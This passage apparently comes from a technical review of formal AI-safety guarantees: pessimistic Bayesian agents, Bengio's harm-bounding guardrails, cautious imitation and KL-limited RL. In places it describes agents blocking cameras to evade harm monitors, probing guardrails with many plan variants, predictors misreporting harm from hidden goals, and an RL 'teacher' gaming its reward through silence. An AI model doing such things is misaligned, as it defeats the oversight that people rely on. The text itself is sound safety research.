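Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, and describing E takes ten extra bits, so that c<sub>E</sub> is 2<sup>−10</sup> under a simplicity prior. To keep the failure probability at 1%, 1 − β can be at most

0.01 × 2<sup>−10</sup> × 2<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

This is about a thousandth of the value needed just to keep the true hypothesis in the plausible set, because the set must also contain that hypothesis's event-penalty model.

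If mentor-led training before deployment raises the weight of the true hypothesis to 0.5, the permitted 1 − β rises to about 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. More training would add little, because w(μ) can at most double from there and mentor-led data do not change c<sub>E</sub> unless E happens. For complicated events, c<sub>E</sub> then becomes the main limit on 1 − β.

| Prior weight of the true hypothesis | Extra bits needed to describe E | Largest 1 − β for a 1% failure probability |
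|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 10 | 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> |

The theorem is about one event at a time, but its proof shows that the failure probabilities for different events don't add up, because every failure requires the weight of the true hypothesis to fall too low. If that weight stays high enough to keep one event-penalty model in the plausible set, it also keeps in every other model with the same or a larger c<sub>E</sub> whose event has not happened. The 1% in the second row of the table therefore covers all events of up to ten extra bits together.

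Cohen most wants the agent to avoid the event "everyone is probably about to be dead". It is hard to know how many bits it would take to describe this event. The description can use whatever the true hypothesis already contains, so a model that represents people might need only a short addition, but ten bits seems very optimistic.

Cohen thinks, based on the keyboard example, that a much lower β might be enough in practice. The theorem relies on artificial models in which reward has ended, but in the keyboard example an ordinary hypothesis is enough to deter the agent. If the agent finds it plausible that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, then the pessimistic value of seizing the keyboard can be no higher than the value under that hypothesis, which is low. If this hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.1, any β of 0.9 or more is enough to include it. An ordinary Bayesian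 agent would have a reason to seize the keyboard, because doing so would reveal which account of reward is correct and it could adjust its strategy afterwards.

This argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter say that people should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones. It also works only if the prior gives the benign hypothesis enough weight, and the keyboard hypothesis may well be shorter to write down than the benign one.

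### Which events the theorem covers

The proof requires the model class to contain the event-penalty model for E, and many classes would not. For example, a class whose models differ only in the friction of a robot's wheels could include the true model of a simple world but no model that predicts a sudden, permanent end to reward. The proof does not work for such a class, even with β very close to one.

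Cohen and Hutter ensure that the class contains the necessary models by including every hypothesis that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. The program must then be able to check for E at every step without exceeding that limit. If the class contains every hypothesis that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps, then the theorem covers every event that a program can recognize in polynomial time. The designers therefore need an upper limit on how hard the bad outcome is to compute, but they don't need to define the outcome.

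In the theorem, "happen" refers only to the action that completes an event, so the mentor may complete an event that the agent has made unavoidable. Suppose the agent steers a vehicle onto a slope from which every further action leads over a cliff, and E is the action that takes the vehicle over the edge. All options then have a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent defers and the mentor takes the last action. The theorem still holds, although the agent caused the crash in the ordinary sense.

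The event-penalty model does provide some protection earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the edge in ten steps has a value of at most about 0.1 under that model, because it can collect only ten more rewards. The agent will therefore stay off the slope if any other policy has a higher pessimistic value. To get a guarantee, one can redefine the event as "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to a crash", which happens as soon as the vehicle turns onto the slope. Cohen recommends this but warns that the new event may be harder to compute than the crash itself, so the theorem may not cover it.

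The theorem also protects only against first occurrences. If the mentor presses the red button once and reward continues, this refutes the model that predicted otherwise, and the agent is free to press the button from then on. The agent can become useful this way, since each thing the mentor does expands what the agent may do. But an action that was harmless once may be harmful in other circumstances. If the mentor has pressed the button only by day, the theorem covers "pressing the button at night" as a separate, unprecedented event, but this event takes more bits to describe and so requires a higher β.

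Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary that they call "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". If a program can use little computation to recognize the actions that the mentor has no chance of taking, then the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches one as β does. The corollary applies only to actions whose probability is exactly zero, so it doesn't cover a key that a human mentor might press by mistake once in a billion tries.

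All of this makes the agent reluctant to do anything new, even when it would be useful. A higher β also means the agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself, and Cohen worries that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might mostly defer.

### Doing better than the mentor

Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which the pessimistic agent does not become indistinguishable from a system that imitates its mentor as β approaches one. This matters because if greater pessimism only made the agent more like its mentor, designers might as well build the imitator.

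The agent has two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 0.75. By the performance theorem, the agent's value must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every step. An agent that alternated between tails and heads would fall short. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value just before each tails would be about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. The agent has to choose heads more often to make up for this, and Cohen and Hutter prove that its long-run share of heads stays above one half, with probability one, for every β. With a discount factor of 0.9, their proof gives at least 51%, though the true share could be much higher.

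An outside observer who counts the actions will eventually become 99% certain that they do not come from a fair coin. If the mentor had chosen every action, this would happen with only a small probability. So the agent can guarantee an event that would have been unlikely under the mentor alone.

This is compatible with the precedent theorem because the theorem makes an exception for the mentor. "The observer becomes 99% certain" is an event that is easy to compute and has never happened before, so if β is high enough, the agent will probably not choose the particular heads that convinces the observer. Since the event is still certain to happen, the mentor must almost always complete it. The agent can therefore satisfy the theorem even though its behaviour makes the event inevitable.

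The example also shows that the agent can outperform its mentor, which is the main reason to prefer it to an imitator. Cohen and Hutter do not prove how far this advantage extends in complex environments. They argue informally that an agent with a pessimism level of 99% should act on any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99% certain, and that humans very often miss such patterns. This is plausible, but the safety theorem requires a far higher pessimism level. With 1 − β at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, the pattern would have to be more than 99.9995% certain, and people probably overlook fewer patterns that strong.

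Cohen developed both approaches in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), which begins with the pessimistic agent and then applies similar principles to an imitator. The imitator's guarantee has a different form. If an event's probability has an upper limit when the demonstrator acts, it also has one when the imitator acts, so the guarantee can apply even to events with a nonzero probability under the demonstrator.

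Both systems need good estimates of their own uncertainty, which take a lot of computation. The last part of the thesis addresses this for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Cohen's version takes only slightly more than ten times as long, and it outperforms other fast methods on standard regression tests. However, Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from examples, which is much easier than weighing every computable model of the world.

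## Bengio and colleagues' bounds on the probability of harm

Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives a safety guarantee for one particular kind of agent. Bengio and colleagues wanted a check that works whatever kind of agent proposes the action, so they designed a predictor instead of an agent. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if this bound is above a threshold. The mathematics uses only a set of hypotheses, their posterior weights and the probability of harm under each, with no reward, mentor or discount factor.

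Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) why the check has to run while the agent is working. Tests before deployment are spot checks. They can reveal problems, but passing them proves little, because real use may differ from the test and an AI system may recognize a test and behave well during it. A guardrail checks each action in the situation where it would happen, so nobody has to foresee every situation.

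Harm is a yes-or-no variable in these results. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, an action leads to a calm situation with probability 0.9 and to a risky one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that someone gets hurt 1% of the time in the calm situation and 50% of the time in the risky one. Under that hypothesis, the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

### Weight times harm

In his February 2024 essay, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. To find such a hypothesis, he suggested multiplying each hypothesis's posterior weight by its probability of harm and looking for a product above some threshold. Bengio and colleagues instead select the hypothesis with the largest product and use that hypothesis's probability of harm as the estimate.

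Hypotheses A, B, C and D have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 and give harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. Multiplying each weight by its harm probability gives 0.007, 0.010, 0.032 and 0.018. C has the largest product, so the product rule selects it, and the estimate is 0.40.

The paper's Proposition 3.3 assumes i.i.d. data and the other conditions under which the true hypothesis's weight converges to one. Under these assumptions, with probability one, there is a time N after which the selected hypothesis's estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as the true probability.

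The proof takes two steps. The selected hypothesis has the largest product, so

selected weight × selected harm ≥ true weight × true harm

where "true" refers to the true hypothesis. With i.i.d. data the true hypothesis eventually has the highest weight and keeps it. From then on, replacing the selected weight by the true weight can only make the left side larger. The true weight then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves selected harm ≥ true harm.

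After time N, a guardrail would not need the product, because the top-ranked hypothesis would be the true one and its probability of harm would be exactly right. The product rule is useful because it can succeed earlier. The proof only requires the true hypothesis to have at least as much weight as the selected one. With C selected, the estimate of 0.40 is high enough if A, B or C is true, but too low if D is true, because D has less weight than C and the real probability of harm is 0.90. If C's weight stayed at 0.08, the rule would switch to D once D's weight passed about 0.036, well before D reached the top of the ranking.

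However, nobody can tell when N has passed, so designers cannot know when the guardrail has become reliable. The i.i.d. assumption also fits a working agent badly, because each action affects what the system observes next. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the assumption unrealistic. A designer could get roughly suitable data by running a fixed policy many times and sampling moments at random from the recordings, but that is closer to learning from old records than to supervising an agent at work.

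### A bound for any data

Proposition 4.3 drops the i.i.d. assumption. The data may depend on the agent's earlier actions, the environment may change, and two hypotheses may even be identical. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every possible action:

true probability of harm ≤ (largest product of weight and harm) ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true hypothesis)

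The bound follows almost immediately from the posterior floor. For each hypothesis, multiply its posterior weight by the probability of harm under it. The true hypothesis's product can't exceed the largest product, so dividing the largest product by the true hypothesis's posterior weight gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The floor limits how small that weight can be.

The bound is correct but usually far too high. Suppose A, B, C and D each started with a prior weight of 0.25, and let δ be 0.05. The divisor is then 0.0125, and the bound is 0.032 ÷ 0.0125 = 2.56, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound can be far too high even when the hypotheses agree. If the probability of harm were 0.01 under all four, the largest product would be A's 0.007 and the bound would be 0.56. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would then reject an action that is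 99% safe under every hypothesis.

By the same calculation, the guardrail in Bengio's earlier proposal would have to reject any action with a product above 0.00125 to keep the true probability of harm below 0.1 with 95% confidence in this example. If it applied a threshold of 0.1 to the product, D could never cause a rejection, because its weight of 0.02 limits its product to 0.02.

### Keeping every hypothesis above a relative cut-off

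Proposition 4.5 gives a much tighter bound by excluding implausible hypotheses. The predictor ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps, regardless of their weights.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Combined weight down to this rank | Weight ÷ combined weight | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
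|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | no | yes |
| Estimate | | | | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The theorem applies when α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is then at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every action. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight stays above α at every step. The combined weight in the rule is never more than 1, so a hypothesis with a weight above α always passes. The true hypothesis is therefore in the set, and the committee argument gives the bound.

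If the four hypotheses started with equal weights and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0125. A value of 0.01 meets this condition, but 0.05 doesn't, and its failure probability could be as high as 20%. This matters if D is true:

| Method | Estimate | If D is true and harm has a probability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.067 | too low |
| Product rule | 0.40 | too low |
| α = 0.05 | 0.40 | too low |
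| α = 0.01 | 0.90 | high enough |
| Weak bound (Proposition 4.3) | 2.56 | high enough, but useless |

If D is true here, its weight must have fallen from 0.25 to 0.02 through bad luck. The chance of that is at most 8%, which is small but not negligible for a serious harm.

A fixed cut-off at α would be enough for this proof, but the relative rule has the advantage of never returning an empty set. If a thousand hypotheses had equal weights of 0.001, a fixed cut-off of 0.01 would exclude them all, while the relative rule with the same α would keep a hundred. The choice of which hundred to keep would be arbitrary, so the true hypothesis could easily be excluded. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in this case, because an α of 0.01 is far too large for a prior weight of 0.001.

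The guarantee covers every action at once because the bound can fail only if the true hypothesis drops out of the plausible set. This is important for a guardrail that supervises an untrusted agent, because the agent could propose a thousand variations of a plan until one passed, and the bound would still hold for that one. The guarantee applies only when the predictor calculates the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an approximate predictor, and they add that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

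### Many small risks

The bound limits the probability of harm from a single action, so the total risk over many actions can be much higher. In Bengio and colleagues' simulated test of the guardrails, an episode lasts at most 25 actions. If each action has a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of harm over 25 actions is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%, even though every action met the threshold.

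Keeping the total risk from 25 such actions below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.002, and for a thousand actions, about 0.00005. The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so it does not grow with the number of actions. With δ at 0.05 and 25 actions at a threshold of 0.002, the total probability of harm is at most 0.05 + 25 × 0.002 = 0.10.

A guardrail could also keep a running total of the bounds for the actions it has allowed and stop the agent when the total reaches a fixed limit. Harmless routine actions would add little to the total if their bounds were very low. But pessimism tends to make bounds too high, so an agent that works for a long time might reach the limit without having done anything dangerous.

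### Someone has to say what harm is

Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid a disaster that nobody has described. The harm bounds lack this property, because every hypothesis must already assign a probability to the harm variable. Bengio and colleagues say developers would not have to write a precise safety rule. They still require some process that generates data about harm, however, and they leave building that process to future work.

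Bengio advises against having people label examples of harm, because a system could learn to match the labels without learning what they mean. He would start from a description in ordinary language, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the result of a democratic process, and let the system consider every plausible interpretation of it. Each interpretation would be part of a hypothesis, so the worst-case rule would reject an action that is harmful under any plausible interpretation.

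Acting on the worst-case plausible reading of a text is attractive when the readings differ over rare cases. With a broad text, it could stop the agent from acting, since under some plausible reading of a declaration of rights, almost any decision about public money is a violation. Observations may not rule out such a reading, because hypotheses that differ only in what counts as harm fit the data equally well unless the data contain evidence about what is harmful.

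### Harm and the record of harm

Even good evidence about harm usually comes from an instrument or report. If the instrument fails, the hypothesis that the harm signal tracks actual harm loses weight to the hypothesis that it tracks recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the set of plausible hypotheses can offer some protection before the first failure.

As long as the recording works, both hypotheses describe the data equally well, so the posterior floor applies to both. If α is below δ times the smaller of their prior weights, the plausible set contains both throughout that time with probability at least 1 − δ. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the equipment as harmful, the guardrail will reject the first attempt at tampering.

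Suppose the hypothesis about recorded harm has a weight of 0.95 and the one about actual harm has 0.05. An agent proposes to block a camera and run a machine without its safety cover. The probability of harm is 0.01 under the first hypothesis, because the camera would record nothing, and 0.95 under the second. The posterior average is 0.057, so a guardrail that used the average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the plan. If α is 0.01, the plausible set contains both hypotheses, so the estimate is 0.95 and the guardrail rejects the plan.

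Suppose the camera falls over by accident, somebody runs the machine without its cover, and the camera misses the injury. The missing signal had a probability of 0.05 under the hypothesis about actual harm and 0.99 under its rival. The weight of the hypothesis about actual harm therefore drops from 0.05 to about 0.003, which is below the cut-off. The next time the agent proposes to cover the camera, the estimate is 0.01 and the guardrail allows the plan.

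So an ordinary equipment fault can remove the protection even if the agent hasn't tampered with anything. The argument also depends on what counts as harm. If only injuries count, the guardrail may allow the agent to cover the camera as a separate step, since nobody gets hurt at that moment. Designers would have to count interference with the monitoring as harm, or base the guardrail on the probability that an action leads to harm later.

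### One reporter who sees the theft

Cohen makes a closely related argument in *Safety cases for Pessimism* about eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. An AI system may have knowledge that its outputs don't reveal, and the problem is to train a "reporter" that accurately reports that knowledge.

In their standard example, the system watches a video feed of a diamond. People label training videos by whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter learns to match the labels. It could do this by translating the system's own knowledge about the diamond or by predicting what a person would say after watching the video. If the labels are correct, both reporters fit them perfectly. They disagree when a thief fools the camera, because a person watching the video would think the diamond was still there.

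Most attempts at the problem look for a training method that produces only the translator. Cohen instead suggests training many reporters that fit the data and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. At least one has to be a translator, but nobody needs to know which. A variation trains a single reporter to match the labels, with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there. It learns to report that the diamond is missing when plausible reporters would give different answers.

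This works only if at least one of the reporters is a translator, which is the same condition the committee had to meet. Training many reporters does not ensure this, because predicting what people will say may be much easier to learn than translating the internal knowledge of a very different kind of system. Wrong labels are another weakness. If one clever theft is labelled "still there" in the training data, the translator fits the data worse than a reporter that imitates a human viewer, just as the hypothesis about actual harm loses weight when the camera fails.

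False alarms may be the most common problem. A reporter can agree with every training label but report a theft whenever the lighting is unfamiliar. If the set includes that reporter, unfamiliar lighting will always trigger the alarm. Cohen would add training data to show that familiar changes are harmless, and would look for ways to make bad reporters more complex so that a less pessimistic system could exclude them. He also suggests limiting pessimism to certain questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary averages for implausible claims, such as that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

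A harm guardrail already limits its pessimism, since it takes the worst case only over the probability of harm. This avoids much pessimism about irrelevant matters, but it doesn't remove strange hypotheses about harm itself. Cohen adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would fail gracefully, not catastrophically. That is true of a single cautious system, though its owner might respond by switching the guardrail off.

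Cohen claims that pessimism can solve the problem of latent knowledge, but one of his co-authors on *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) is more reserved. This co-author introduced a repost of the paper to other safety researchers and expected them to object that the conservative rules are easy and the Bayesian predictor is hard, since even estimating harm may require solving the latent-knowledge problem. The co-author agrees, and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. This seems the better description, because the worst-case rule helps once there are honest candidates to choose from but does little to produce them.

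### From the bounds to the Scientist AI

The guardrail is part of a larger programme that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals. One component generates theories about the world, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people to build more capable AI safely. As a guardrail, it would calculate the probability of various harms from a proposed action and allow or block the action according to people's tolerance for risk. The paper deliberately uses no equations.

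Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero, which is now developing the system. LawZero's research page describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks it. *AI Safety* (2026) puts the same predictor inside a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. In this wider system, a deployment layer compares predicted harms with thresholds that people set in advance.

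In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio said that the guardrail would come first and an agent later. The agent would use the same predictor to estimate the probability that an action achieves the user's goal and stays safe. According to the interview's summary of his view, an agent trained together with its guardrail could not trick it, because one model does both jobs. But as Bengio noted in 2024, a hypothesis missing when the model chooses actions is also missing when it checks them.

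Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave the mathematical case that summer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The paper mainly addresses a danger that the 2024 bounds leave out, which is that the predictor could itself acquire a hidden goal and misreport harm to achieve it. The proposed training method rewards the predictor for approximating the Bayesian posterior on a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after it gives an answer. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. If harm has a probability of 0.067 with the answer and 0.01 without it, releasing the answer raises the odds about sevenfold, and the system stays silent if that exceeds the permitted increase.

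They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of a given harm too much. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

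The inequality is simple algebra, and the case depends on R and C both being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious plan would need many coordinated underestimates of harm, which random errors would hardly ever produce. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours predictors with harmful effects. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a measurement, and the theorem assumes a limit on C outright. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

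The statement also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of hidden goals, since a predictor that misreports harm to serve one is also inaccurate. It doesn't apply to the guardrail's threshold, because lowering the threshold still blocks more useful actions. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attacks through manipulated queries, or errors caused by too little data or computing power.

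The 2026 design addresses the problem of latent knowledge by recording most of its training text as "someone claimed X" and treating "X is true" as a separate, unobserved fact whose probability the predictor must estimate. People can then ask whether the diamond is there, not only what a viewer would say. Bengio and colleagues concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in words. The distinction may also not help much if a camera is faulty, because the design counts a direct measurement as a factual observation. Someone would have to record the reading as "the camera reported no injury" to leave open the possibility that the camera was wrong.

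The two guarantees also measure harm differently. The 2024 bounds limit the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, assuming an exact posterior. The 2026 theorem allows for an imperfectly trained predictor but measures harm according to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers. The predictor's target is the posterior average, not the maximum over a plausible set. Given hypotheses A to D, a predictor that matched this average exactly would report a harm probability of 0.067, even if D were true.

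## Worst case or average over hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 predictor is designed to give the posterior average, while their 2024 harm bounds and Cohen and Hutter's agent both use a worst case. Cohen has co-written designs of both kinds, so researchers are not split into two camps. The disagreement is about hypotheses with very little posterior weight. Averaging reduces their influence in proportion to their weight, and whether that is dangerous depends on how the system uses the average.

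### Copying a person cautiously

The difference is easiest to see in a system that only copies a person and pursues no reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitator with several hypotheses about a human demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take next. The imitator selects the plausible hypotheses with the same kind of relative cut-off α as the harm bounds, then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

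Suppose an imitator of a careful driver reaches a junction with three plausible models, whose posterior weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.691 |
| Turn | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.302 |
| Accelerate | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.007 |
| Ask the driver | | | | 0.35 | 0 |

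The cautious imitator never accelerates on its own, because Model 1 gives accelerating zero probability. An imitator that used the average would accelerate about seven times in a thousand, even if Model 1 is correct and the driver never does. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action can't exceed the true one, so the cautious imitator never chooses an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would.

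This would be worthless if the imitator asked for help all the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over its whole lifetime, is at most

(number of actions ÷ α³) × (24 ÷ prior weight of the true model + 12)

The probability of asking therefore goes to zero, although the number of requests may still grow forever, as with the pessimistic agent.

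The bound is extremely loose. In the earlier toy example, the imitator asked the demonstrator about 487 times per run, while the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>. The demonstrator in that example recommends restaurants to fussy clients, who quit once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. No client quit in any run.

Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so that a driving system, for example, gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, but their upper bound on the probability of a bad event is useful only if the event is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. With two actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.01 and a prior weight of 0.5 on the true model, the bound falls below one only if that probability is less than about 10<sup>−21,000</sup> under the demonstrator. In practice, the result therefore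 gives little information about things the demonstrator does rarely rather than never.

### What a small weight permits

Most developers want a system that does more than copy humans. A common method for language models starts with a base model that predicts human text, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust it to earn more reward. A penalty for moving away from the base model is meant to keep the result recognizably human. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, with the RL-trained agent in place of the true hypothesis and the base model in place of the rival.

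If an agent behaves in a way that the base model would behave one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies it, its KL divergence from the base model is about 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the agent has any chance of doing something to which the base model gives zero probability. So if the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person, an agent with a finite limit on this divergence could never do anything that person would never do.

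Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this protection fails when the base model is a Bayesian average over models of the person it imitates. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the base model is unsure and gives pressing it a probability of 0.01. The base model still imitates the person well by the usual measure of prediction error. If an agent presses the button every time, its one-step KL divergence from the base model is only 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. KL divergence does not obey a triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to the base model without being close to the person.

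The paper's main theorem extends this from one button to a whole policy. Let E be an event that has not happened yet. Every model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. These twins are built like event-penalty models, and past data can't refute them either. If a twin takes Δ extra bits to write down, the twins together have at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the weight of the original models. After E, the agent can switch to the high-reward policy and follow it for the rest of its life with a total penalty of at most Δ bits, or about 21 nats if Δ is 30. Continuing adds no further penalty because the imitator assigns increasing probability to the new behaviour once it has begun.

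Δ covers a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that the search for a good policy needs as input, and a fixed overhead. It does not depend on how much data the imitator has learned from. More data only increases the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this slow growth to the experience of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

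Other penalties can be worse. If the constraint is on total variation distance, which is based on the absolute differences between probabilities, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely. This holds even if the base model is a perfect copy of the person.

Cohen and colleagues address this by using the cautious imitator as the base model. Because it takes a minimum over models, a twin can only lower the probability of a behaviour, whereas in an average it would add probability to behaviour that the demonstrator would never show. If the true model is in the plausible set, the cautious imitator never gives a behaviour more probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Limiting the agent to 10 nats of divergence from the imitator therefore guarantees that it also stays within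 10 nats of the demonstrator.

This caution adds divergence wherever the models disagree. At the driver's junction, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.65, so even the closest policy that always acts diverges from the cautious imitator by 0.43 nats. Over fifty such steps, the divergence would exceed 21 nats even if the agent pursued no reward. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent decline to act and ask for help. Nobody has tested this, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards such an approximation, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

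### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive each student reply was, and the agent received the rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Mixtral was also the base model for the KL constraint, which the researchers built into the agent so that the agent's divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

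With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used much of its limit on the first few replies and could then stay silent using few more nats. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost all of them trying to stay silent and partly succeeded.

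GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified teacher's conversation above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A developer who watches only the divergence per token would have expected fewer empty replies, since spreading the budget over more tokens lowers that figure.

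A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to adopt a pattern that the base model produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, which is a reasonable guess about data they did not inspect. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people the model learned from. The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour within a small budget. It doesn't test the theorem's other ingredient, that policies with nearly maximal reward are themselves simple, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward.

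In a LessWrong forum discussion with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan fails once somebody wants a system to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide in a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The response was that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when the steps leading to it look unlike anything they would have done. This response seems right, and Cohen and colleagues largely accept the limitation. They claim only a path to performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

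### Averaging with a very large loss

The Golden Handcuffs agent (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximizes ordinary expected value, averaged over its hypotheses, and is cautious because the possible loss is large. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of its hypotheses predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a great deal if one of the unfavourable hypotheses is true.

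In the earlier example, the bold plan had an average value of 0.84 and the familiar plan a value of 0.50. If harm has a value of −L instead of 0, the bold plan's average becomes about 0.84 − 0.067L, and the agent prefers the familiar plan once L exceeds about 5. If the average probability of harm were one in a billion, L would have to be about 400 million for the agent to prefer the familiar plan.

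The agent also yields to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or less. Let p be the probability that every reward from now on will be −L, whatever the agent does. The expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p is 2 ÷ (L + 1). If L is a billion, a probability of two in a billion makes the agent yield.

This protects against unforeseen disasters only if hypotheses that predict −L have enough weight when something new happens. Ebtekar and Cohen identify such moments by their low stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the start and halts exactly at the present moment. The concept comes from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk, Dusko Pavlovic and others. A short program can halt when somebody first presses a red button, so that moment has a low stopping complexity. An uneventful moment at step 8,412,907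 usually has a higher one, because the program must contain that number, which takes about 23 bits plus some overhead.

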